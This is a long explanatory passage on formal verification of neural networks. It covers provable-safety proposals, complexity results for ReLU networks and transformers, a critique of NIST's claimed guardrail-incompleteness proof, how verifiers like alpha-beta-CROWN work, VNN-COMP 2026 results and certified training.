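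One proposal for handling human behaviour is to list everything a person might do and prove that the system is safe in every case, so that nobody has to predict what the person will do. It is hard to decide what to put on the list. A car may have to crawl past every pavement if the list includes pedestrians stepping into the road at any moment, but if that is left out, the proof won't cover a pedestrian who does it.

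They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument seems weaker, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every way things could go wrong. A world model inside an AI's weights may also be no use to the people who need to inspect it.

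A more practical suggestion is to specify the whole system instead of its parts. An engineer can require a car to avoid collisions without attempting the impossible task of defining correct object detection for its camera network. A proof that the car meets this requirement must then assume something about how often the network misses a person.

The proponents' best answer is to verify less ambitious targets. Dalrymple and colleagues list several that don't need an elaborate world model, including machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in approved places. A reader who replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accused Dickson of ignoring these and attacking a far more ambitious version. That criticism is partly fair, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system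 that would check whether any given DNA sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound, which would require biological knowledge we don't have. A synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a list needs much less, but it won't stop a pathogen that nobody has listed.

Proponents also suggest designing AI systems to be provable, as programmers do when they rewrite a loop that their verifier can't handle. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes applying this idea to a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the network's method as Python code, and the researchers then used Dafny to prove that the method adds any numbers correctly. Tegmark calls this a toy example. It also had the advantage that addition already has a definition, which could serve as the specification. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning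 at what machine learning does best.

### Where the dispute stood in 2026

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving theorems but expected it to help much less with modelling and specification. The large AI-written proofs of 2026 fit that expectation so far, since they cover software whose behaviour was already precise enough to model.

ARIA, a British government research agency, provides the clearest sign of a change in plans. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with ambitions close to those of Dalrymple, who worked there. It aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". The programme's director revised this aim in May 2026 (Ammann, 2026). Timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, and AI has progressed faster than expected. ARIA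 moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools and chose cybersecurity as the first application.

The revised thesis still covers the physical world, including power grids, medical devices and neural networks that control machinery. But for scientific models with uncertain causes, such as models of epidemics or the economy, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to check carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions, and research on how the people affected by a system should help decide which risks are acceptable. It also treats Dickson's question of whether a proof belongs to the machine in front of the buyer as an open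 problem.

Irving and co-authors' June 2026 survey of formal-methods experts also had a narrower target. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs. That task is closer to the conventional verification that produced seL4. Securing the infrastructure could make a model harder to steal or tamper with, but it would not establish that the model's answers are safe.

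Some researchers remain more ambitious. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a keynote abstract from that same month's PLDI programming-languages conference, disputes the common view that formal methods are too rigid or unscalable for the most advanced models. It describes methods that certify particular properties, such as whether a model writes secure code and how likely a conversation is to turn catastrophic. Certifying that likelihood still requires a way to decide which conversations count as catastrophic.

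## Why does the number of cases explode inside a network?

A precise property can still be hard to check. Settling whether the tiny network's y is ever above 2.5 means dealing with all four activation patterns. A third ReLU unit would allow up to eight patterns, and k units allow up to 2ᵏ.

### One linear function per pattern

Within a single pattern, a network is very simple. The pattern fixes which units are on, so the output is just a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, which mathematicians call a linear function. The tiny network has one such function for each pattern:

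| h1 | h2 | y | Largest y in the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x1 | 2, for example at (1, 0) |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

So y never exceeds 2, and the specification holds for every allowed input. Computers can quickly find the largest value of a linear function over a region with flat sides, even with thousands of variables, using linear programming. The difficulty is the number of regions. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so it has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. According to *Reluplex*, solvers that treat each unit as a choice between two cases show this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory, so they can handle only very small networks.

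### Most patterns may never occur

Some patterns are impossible. In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues give the example of two units that can't both be on, because they receive the same single input, one with a positive weight and the other with the matching negative weight.

For a network with two inputs, each unit in the first layer draws a straight line across the square of inputs. The unit is on to one side of the line and off on the other. Two crossing lines make four regions. A third line can pass through at most three of them, which makes seven regions instead of eight. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give the general formula for m units in one hidden layer and n inputs, with typical weights:

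number of patterns = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. Ten units with two inputs have 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 patterns, not 1,024. A single layer of 300 units with five inputs, the same number as ACAS Xu, would have about 20 billion, which is still a lot of linear programs but far fewer than 10⁹⁰.

In deeper networks the lines bend, and the largest possible number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of layers. The typical number is much smaller. Hanin and Rolnick proved that for random weights, under certain conditions, the average grows no faster than the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of the number of layers. They also trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits and counted the patterns on two-dimensional slices through the space of possible pictures. For a network with three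 layers of 20 units, their estimate for such a slice is 60²/2 = 1,800 patterns, compared with 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, ways to set the units on or off. The counts started near the estimates and changed little during training.

This offers limited reassurance for pictures, because a slice has two dimensions and each of these pictures consists of 784 numbers. When a layer has no more units than the network has inputs, the formula gives 2ᵐ again, so a layer of 300 units that takes a photograph as input could have all 2³⁰⁰ patterns. The reduction in patterns is therefore enormous for a network that takes five flight measurements but may disappear for one that takes camera images.

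Finding out which patterns occur also takes time. Böing and colleagues tried to list them for a network with 19 ReLU units, which has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations. Listing every combination and then discarding the impossible ones was infeasible. Checking after each layer worked, because if no input can produce a given pattern in the first layer, the program can drop every combination that begins with it. For a network with 38 units, the listing took 15 hours, and checking a property then took about five and a half minutes. A general solver, MathSAT, checked the same property in 43 minutes without a list, so at these speeds making the list saves time only if there are at least 24 properties to check.

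### Branches without labels

Ordinary programs have the same problem. A program with k if-statements in a row can have 2ᵏ paths. Böing and colleagues translate a network into such a program, with one if-statement for each ReLU unit. Each path in the translated program is simpler than most program paths because it contains no loops and computes a linear function.

But a programmer usually writes a branch for a reason. In the file-locking program, a branch tested whether the version number had changed, so a verifier could track that one fact and ignore the actual numbers. A branch in a network might test whether 0.61x1 + 0.35x2 − 0.37x3 is positive. Training produced those weights because they lowered the loss, and nobody recorded what the test was for or which other units do a similar job. A researcher may later discover that a unit responds to, say, vertical edges, but that description is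 rarely exact enough to use in a proof.

Networks are also much harder to divide into parts than the adder, whose stages each pass on only a single bit. In a fully connected network like those for ACAS Xu, every unit in a layer receives the output of every unit in the previous layer. An engineer therefore can't find a point where so little information passes through that a short precondition would let them ignore the earlier layers.

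### A network that encodes a logic puzzle

*Reluplex*, by Guy Katz and colleagues, argued in 2017 that no method is likely to avoid the cases altogether for every network, because a fast method that did so could also quickly solve 3-SAT, a famously hard problem in logic.

A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three terms joined by "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. For example:

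(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

Setting a, b and d to true and c to false works. Checking a proposed answer is easy, and problems with this feature form the class NP. 3-SAT is NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. (A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's length.) Nobody knows a fast method for 3-SAT, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

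To turn a puzzle into a network, write true as 1 and false as 0. The network computes "not a" as 1 − a, and it computes a clause as:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

| True terms | 1 − a − b − c | After ReLU | Clause output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The output is 1 exactly when at least one term is true. The ReLU stops a clause with three true terms from counting more than a clause with one. The network then adds up the outputs for all m clauses. The sum is m only if every clause is true, so checking whether the network can ever output m is the same as checking whether the puzzle has a solution.

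However, a network also accepts fractions. If every variable is 0.5, every term is 0.5 too, including the "not" terms. The three terms add up to 1.5, the ReLU outputs 0, and the clause counts as true. Every puzzle, even a contradictory one, would then appear to have a solution. The precondition can't rule out fractions because it consists of linear inequalities, and any set of these that allows both 0 and 1 also allows everything in between, so the network itself has to detect them.

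The original proof tried to do this with ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number, and required the result to be between 0 and ε. This was supposed to hold only when x was close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it doesn't work. If ε is 0.1 and x is 0.5, for example, both ReLUs output 0 and the test accepts x. Their replacement is:

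ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

This equals −x below ½ and x − 1 from there upwards, so it is 0 only at 0 and 1. Requiring it to be 0 for every input completes the proof. (Katz and colleagues also repaired the step, in a slightly different way, in a longer version of their paper.)

Sälzer and Lange also fixed the other half of the argument, the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but had not shown that the counterexample can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange guess the activation pattern instead and solve the linear program that remains. Their approach also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLU units. If that number stays below a fixed limit, a fast method exists, however many inputs the network has.

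Their expanded version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), shows that simplifying the network in other ways hardly helps. The problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard in networks with more layers when the weights and constants are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value. They conclude that researchers are unlikely to find a practically useful class of networks for which verification is always fast.

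Strictly, the NP-complete problem is finding a counterexample. A counterexample is short and easy to check, but nobody knows how to give an equally short proof of "no counterexample exists" for every network where that is true.

### Inputs of any length

The networks described so far take a fixed number of inputs. Language models use a design called the transformer, which accepts symbol sequences of different lengths. Its central operation, attention, lets the calculation at each position use information from other positions in the sequence.

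Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that accept or reject a sequence. They asked whether any method can always determine if a given transformer accepts at least one sequence. Many verification questions take this form. For instance, to check that a transformer accepts only messages in which a valid value follows each keyword, a verifier looks for an accepted message that breaks the rule.

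| Setting | Does a method exist that always answers? |
|---|---|
| Any length, exact arithmetic | No |
| Any length, precision that grows slowly with length | No |
| Length up to a given limit | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete or worse |
| Any length, fixed precision | Yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard |

The first two results are undecidability results like the one for ordinary programs. They apply to transformers with sufficiently expressive attention and position information. The proof uses a puzzle about whether tiles from a given set can be laid in rows of one, two, three and so on, starting and finishing with particular tiles and following rules about which tiles may be neighbours. No method can answer this for every set of tiles. Sälzer and colleagues showed how to build, for any such puzzle, a transformer that accepts a sequence exactly when it describes a correct tiling.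 The transformer uses attention to look up each tile's neighbours, even when they are far apart in the sequence. A verifier that could always tell whether such a transformer accepts at least one sequence could therefore solve every tiling puzzle.

If the length is limited, the search must end because there are finitely many sequences to try, though a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ sequences of length 1,000. The problem is NP-complete if running time is measured against the limit itself. But a limit of 1,000 takes only four digits to write, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete if running time is measured against the number of digits. NEXPTIME is the class of problems where even checking a proposed answer may take exponential time. Its hardest problems have been proven to have no fast solution, while this is only widely believed for the hardest problems in NP.

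Fixed precision also makes the search finite. A computer that stores each number in b bits can represent only 2ᵇ values, so a transformer running on it can make only a limited number of distinctions. For transformers whose position information repeats regularly, Sälzer and colleagues proved that any very long accepted sequence contains a stretch whose removal doesn't change the result. If such a transformer accepts any sequence, it therefore accepts one below a certain length, although that length can be exponential in the size of the transformer.

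Real models have fixed precision and a limited input length, so the undecidability results don't strictly apply to them, just as the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to a computer with finite memory. But verifying them can still be very hard. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified transformer whose attention picks out exactly one position at a time. They showed that a small one can count up to 2 to the power of 2ᴺ, where N reflects its size. Under standard assumptions, determining whether such a transformer accepts any input at all takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

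The undecidability proof by Sälzer and colleagues uses attention that gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions. Most real transformers use softmax, which gives every position some weight, and Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their result holds for softmax. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved that softmax transformers can carry out any computation if they can write out intermediate steps. General questions about such models are therefore undecidable, but the proof doesn't settle the case of a transformer that only reads and classifies. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) also proves undecidability for a rival to the transformer, again with no limit on the input length.

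### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a mathematical proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that stop a chatbot from answering dangerous requests, and an adversarial prompt is one written to get past them. NIST compared the result to Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The announcement is based on *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), by a NIST scientist whose 2025 preprint contains the proofs.

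The theorem is narrower than the announcement. Vassilev argues that for every checker, a program that accepts a statement only when given a valid proof of it, there is a true statement about some blocked prompt x that the checker will never accept. That statement, "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", is about how far the prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful.

The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose the checker accepted such statements however large n was. Someone could then write a program that tries every blocked prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof, and then prints that prompt. The program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and n is a million, the program is about 10,020 bits long. Yet it prints a prompt that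 supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so above some n the checker never accepts such a statement, even though infinitely many are true.

The argument assumes arbitrarily long prompts, unlimited computing power, infinitely many blocked prompts and a checker that never accepts a false statement. It also assumes that a program can list the blocked prompts, which is odd for a result meant to show that guardrails can't recognise them all.

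A filter can block a prompt without measuring how compressible it is, so Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. A rule that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" takes one line of code and covers infinitely many prompts, including ones whose incompressibility nobody could prove. A guardrail that blocks everything is finite and lets no adversarial prompt through. It would be useless, but the theorem doesn't require guardrails to be useful, so it can't rule this one out. Nor can it rule out a system that answers only questions from a short approved list, which might be useful.

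A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt, but its proof has a gap. If n is larger than the longest prompt plus a few bits, a program that prints the prompt is short enough to make the statement about compression false for every prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't accept the statement. But a checker should reject false statements, and the theorem was supposed to establish that there is a true one it doesn't accept.

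Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, states the same limit more cleanly. Beyond some n, no fixed proof system can prove both that an AI's behaviour in a given case complies with a policy and that no program of n bits or fewer can produce the description of that case. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't support Hasan's further claim that the system cannot certify all complex cases of compliance. Here too, the limit comes entirely from the claim about program length. If the policy is that answers must be under 100 words, a word counter can certify any compliant answer, however complex.

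Attackers still get past guardrails regularly, and NIST advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. That advice is sensible, but the support for it comes from the record of successful attacks rather than the proof. The proof also has no bearing on whether a verifier can prove a particular property of a particular network.

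### Hard in the worst case

NP-completeness is a better-founded reason for pessimism, but it too is easy to overstate. Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no method is fast on every network, but most networks could still be easy to verify.

3-SAT and related problems are the best example of problems that are NP-complete in general but often solvable in practice. Engineers use satisfiability solvers to check chip designs and software, and these solvers handle many large industrial problems. When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, a modern solver identifies the few guesses that caused it and never tries that combination again. In a problem with a lot of structure, one contradiction can eliminate a vast number of cases. Without such structure, even a small puzzle can be too hard for the same solver.

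Trained networks may have structure that a verifier can use. The networks in the hardness proof are artificial, with weights chosen to encode a logic puzzle, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce similar ones. Katz and colleagues found that their verifier could ignore many of the ReLU units during a search, and they proved properties of ACAS Xu networks that would have been infeasible to check one activation pattern at a time. The choice of method also matters a great deal. Z3, another widely used solver, needed more than five days on the 38-unit network that MathSAT handled in 43 minutes.

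Naseer, Hasan and Shafique had built a model checker for neural networks, but the state-space explosion limited it to small ones. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (2023) describes how they shrank the state space and divided the inputs into smaller ranges. These changes made the checker up to 8,000 times faster, and they applied it to networks with about 80 times as many parameters.

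But the analogy with industrial satisfiability problems is limited, because many of those problems come from circuits and programs that people designed in parts, and a trained network has no such design to exploit. A verifier can also settle some properties and fail on another, as happened when the one that settled other ACAS Xu properties ran out of time on the seventh.

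## How do neural network verifiers work, and how large a network can they handle?

Most neural network verifiers first calculate limits on the output that hold for every allowed input. They divide the problem into cases only if those limits are too loose to settle the question, so they avoid going through the activation patterns one by one.

### Solving the tiny network three ways

The tiny network computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The specification is that y is at most 2.5. Working through all four patterns showed that y never exceeds 2, but a verifier first tries a method that needs less computation.

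The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. According to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), this takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary calculation. In our example, both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2. ReLU turns each of these ranges into 0 to 2, so y lies between 0 and 4. This range is correct, but it doesn't settle whether y can exceed 2.5.

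The limit of 4 is too high because interval arithmetic treats the two hidden units as independent. They cannot both reach 2 at once, because h1 reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and h2 reaches 2 only when x2 is −1.

A linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, so ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 1. Using this for both hidden units gives:

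y ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which interval arithmetic could not make them do. But 3 is still more than 2.5.

The third method is to split the problem into cases. If h1 is off, y equals h2, which is at most 2, so that case meets the specification. If h1 is on, the linear relaxation of h2 gives y ≤ 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1, a bound that can be as high as 3. The verifier therefore splits this case again, according to whether h2 is on. With both units on, y = 2x1, and with only h1 on, y = x1 + x2. Neither can exceed 2, so the specification holds in every case.

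This took three cases instead of four because, with h1 off, the verifier didn't need to check h2 on and h2 off separately. In a network with 300 units, finishing a case early can avoid separate checks of an enormous number of on/off patterns.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

A team led from the University of Illinois applies the same ideas to much larger networks in its verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the team's description of the method.

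The verifier begins with bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, a range for the sum that enters each hidden unit. A unit is always on if its whole range is positive and always off if its whole range is negative. Only units whose range includes both signs are undecided and need a relaxation.

In the robustness example at (0.5, 0.25), changes of up to 0.1 keep x1 + x2 between 0.55 and 0.95 and x1 − x2 between 0.05 and 0.45, so there is nothing to split. With changes of up to 0.2, x1 − x2 can range from −0.15 to 0.65, so h2 becomes undecided.

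The verifier encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the graph, as before. The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1, and the best slope depends on which limit is being computed. Suppose the verifier is computing a lower limit on the tiny network's y over the whole square. A slope of 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2x1, which can be as low as −2. A slope of 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which is y's true minimum. The "alpha" part of the method starts with initial slopes and improves them in small gradient steps, much as training improves weights. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid limit, so stopping early only makes the limit less precise.

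If the limits are still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and another where it is off, and recalculates the limits in each. It discards any case that now satisfies the specification and splits the rest again. If no cases remain, it has proved that the network meets the specification.

The "beta" part uses the condition that defines each case. When only h1 is on, y = x1 + x2, which can be as low as −2 in the square. But this case includes only inputs for which x1 + x2 is at least 0. The verifier can therefore subtract β(x1 + x2) from y, for any β of at least 0, and still have a valid lower limit on y. With β = 1 the expression becomes 0, so y is at least 0. This turns the condition into ordinary arithmetic, which a graphics card can do for many cases at once.

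For a network with few inputs, it may be easier to split the input ranges than the units. If a verifier cuts the tiny network's square into strips in which x2 varies by no more than w, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 2 + w, so four strips of width 0.5 are enough to prove that y ≤ 2.5. Splitting inputs is hopeless for pictures, because halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

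Many verifiers also search for a counterexample before attempting a proof. They use gradients to change the input, instead of the weights, to bring the output closer to a violation. If they find a counterexample, no proof exists and they can stop.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

*Reluplex*, which proved properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks in 2017, instead extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It gave each ReLU two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, and temporarily allowed their values to violate the ReLU function. It then corrected these violations one at a time and split a ReLU into cases only after correcting it five times. Often, after it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits it had calculated were enough to determine which case applied to each of the others.

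Reluplex was a big improvement on general-purpose solvers. The researchers tested it and three other solvers on eight simple problems about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours for each. Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them, and Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds for the slowest.

Realistic properties took much longer. One required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a set limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, using about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four.

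Nine years later, the organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the same networks. These included the ones on which Reluplex had run out of time. Three tools answered all 186. They ran on modern graphics cards, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. (Each proof still covers a single instruction, not a whole encounter in which both aircraft keep moving.)

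### How tools performed at VNN-COMP 2026

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July. The regular track had 3,373 questions, grouped into 24 benchmarks, or sets of related questions. Each question consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer, and got nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown". The organisers rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, which made the highest possible total 2,400.

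Thirteen tools competed. These were the top six:

| Tool | Score | Questions solved | Answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN had also won the previous year, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. The newcomer in second place, Vibecheck, is more surprising. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, write it in two months. So AI can now help build verifiers for neural networks, as well as write proofs about ordinary software.

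A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple solved 1,551 questions, or 46%, without branch and bound, though the organisers penalised 14 of its other answers. It searches for a counterexample, calculates limits, improves the slopes and then stops, even if the question is unresolved.

Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 94% of the questions overall. This figure is a little flattering, because almost a third of the questions concerned very small networks that classify sentences, and it solved all of those. Without them its share was 91%. It solved every question in 13 of the 24 benchmarks, between 91% and 99% in five more, and between 61% and 89% in the other six. Here are its results on ten of the benchmarks:

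| Benchmark | Parameters (weights and constants) | Numbers in the input | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Generated road pictures | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 (95%) |
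| TinyImageNet picture classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 (89%) |
| Digit and object classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 (84%) |
| CIFAR-100 picture classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 (62%) |

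A property counts as "solved" whether a tool proves it or finds a counterexample. For the sentence classifiers, 662 of the 1,080 answers were counterexamples, as were all 36 answers for the traffic-sign networks. In a separate track, the tools found a counterexample to each of 50 monotonicity properties of ACAS Xu networks.

The percentages also depend on which questions a benchmark includes. For the CIFAR-100 networks, the designers left out pictures that a basic method could already handle, so the benchmark is harder than a random sample would be. Another benchmark deliberately included questions on which alpha-beta-CROWN had already run out of time. The verifier solved 38 of those 60 (63%), whereas it had settled 95% of the much larger set they came from.

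One benchmark used networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles, like the networks in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Four tools solved all 100 puzzles. This doesn't contradict the proof, because each puzzle had at most 100 variables, which is small for a modern satisfiability solver.

### Why the number of parameters is misleading

Alpha-beta-CROWN proved every property of the VGG-16 network but only 62% of the properties of the vision transformers, even though VGG-16 has about 1,900 times as many parameters. So there is no single limit on how large a network a verifier can handle.

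The VGG-16 questions range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 numbers in a photograph. If only one pixel can change, the outputs of most of the network's units may barely change, leaving few units undecided. Each proof also covers only one photograph and altered copies of it.

The time a proof takes can depend heavily on the size of the allowed change, even for one network and one input. At one of the inputs where *Reluplex* tested an ACAS Xu network's robustness, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. A larger region leaves more units undecided and loosens the relaxation of each one.

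The number of inputs matters because it limits how a verifier can divide the problem. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so verifiers can divide the input square into smaller pieces, as in the tiny network. Many of their weights are also zero. With so few inputs, a proof can cover everything the network might receive. One benchmark has 12 questions about whether safety properties of simple control systems, with two to six inputs, hold for every state within set limits. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 12.

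Researchers sometimes use this to avoid the difficulty of describing realistic pictures. In the benchmark of generated road pictures, one network turns five numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead. One number is the vehicle's distance, and the other four control its surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one large network with five inputs and checks that the estimated distance is close to the input distance. This property is much more interesting than robustness to slightly altered pixels. But the proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, and real roads may look different.

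ReluSplitter, a tool for creating harder benchmarks, gives the best evidence that undecided units themselves make verification harder. It rewrites a network to have more undecided units while computing exactly the same function. This doesn't change whether the property holds, but it makes the property harder to prove. Difficulty therefore depends on both the function and the weights used to express it.

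Some types of calculation are also harder to verify than others. A ReLU is easy to enclose between two lines, but attention in a transformer multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and such products are harder to enclose tightly. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one of the usual operations with a simpler one. These transformers classify 32-by-32-pixel pictures with about 60% accuracy. In the competition's questions, each colour value can change by at most one step on a scale of 0 to 255.

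A tool called ACT received credit for all 200 vision-transformer questions, compared with 123 for alpha-beta-CROWN. This result is somewhat suspect because a program that answered "holds" every time would also have received full marks. The benchmark's designers had already removed most pictures for which they could find a counterexample, and no tool found one for any that remained. The designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, and the organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks.

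### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make a network easier to verify by using certified training, which calculates bounds on the network's output over a small region around each training example, then lowers the worst loss those bounds allow. Ordinary training lowers the loss only on the examples themselves.

Suppose the right answer for the tiny network at (0.5, 0.25) is "high", which requires y to be above 0.75, and the developer wants the answer to stay the same when each input changes by up to 0.2. The network outputs 1 at this point, which is correct. But interval arithmetic puts h1 between 0.35 and 1.15 and h2 between 0 and 0.65, so it guarantees only that y is at least 0.35. Certified training would adjust the weights to raise this lower bound above 0.75. The true minimum in the region is 0.6, so the adjustment would partly correct wrong answers the network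 gives for some nearby inputs and partly compensate for the looseness of interval arithmetic.

That second part helps explain why certified training reduces accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report that networks trained this way generally perform far worse on unaltered pictures than conventionally trained ones. They also note that the best current methods rely on interval arithmetic, even though its bounds are loose. Most methods have a setting for how much weight training gives to the worst case, so developers can give up some accuracy for more provable robustness.

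Ladner and colleagues give 2026 figures for some of the best certified networks. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour pictures in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. A change of 2/255 means each colour value can move by up to two steps on the 255-step scale.

| Pictures and allowed change | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and proved robust | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
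| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Requiring robustness to changes of eight steps instead of two lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures by 26 percentage points. That is a large loss for a modest guarantee, since people would struggle to notice even the larger change. A car's camera must also cope with rain, glare and unfamiliar angles, which can change a picture far more.

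The wider network classifies slightly more pictures correctly, but the verifier runs out of time more than twice as often, and the share of pictures proved robust falls by almost six percentage points. Some of the pictures that timed out may well be robust, but the verifier could not prove it within the 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned old and new training methods with equal care and compared them across a range of trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. For small changes to the input, the newer methods performed better than their inventors had reported. For the larger change of 8/255, the gains since the original interval method were only marginal.

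They also criticise the common practice of choosing training settings by checking results on the test images. When they chose settings using separate images, the results were always worse, so published figures probably overstate how well these networks will do on new images.

Verification is slow. For one training method, checking the CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours. Reducing the time limit for each picture from 1,000 seconds to 100 cut this to 227 hours without changing the final comparison. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of giving verifiers ever more time to prove a few extra cases.

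### Proofs about exact numbers and computers that round

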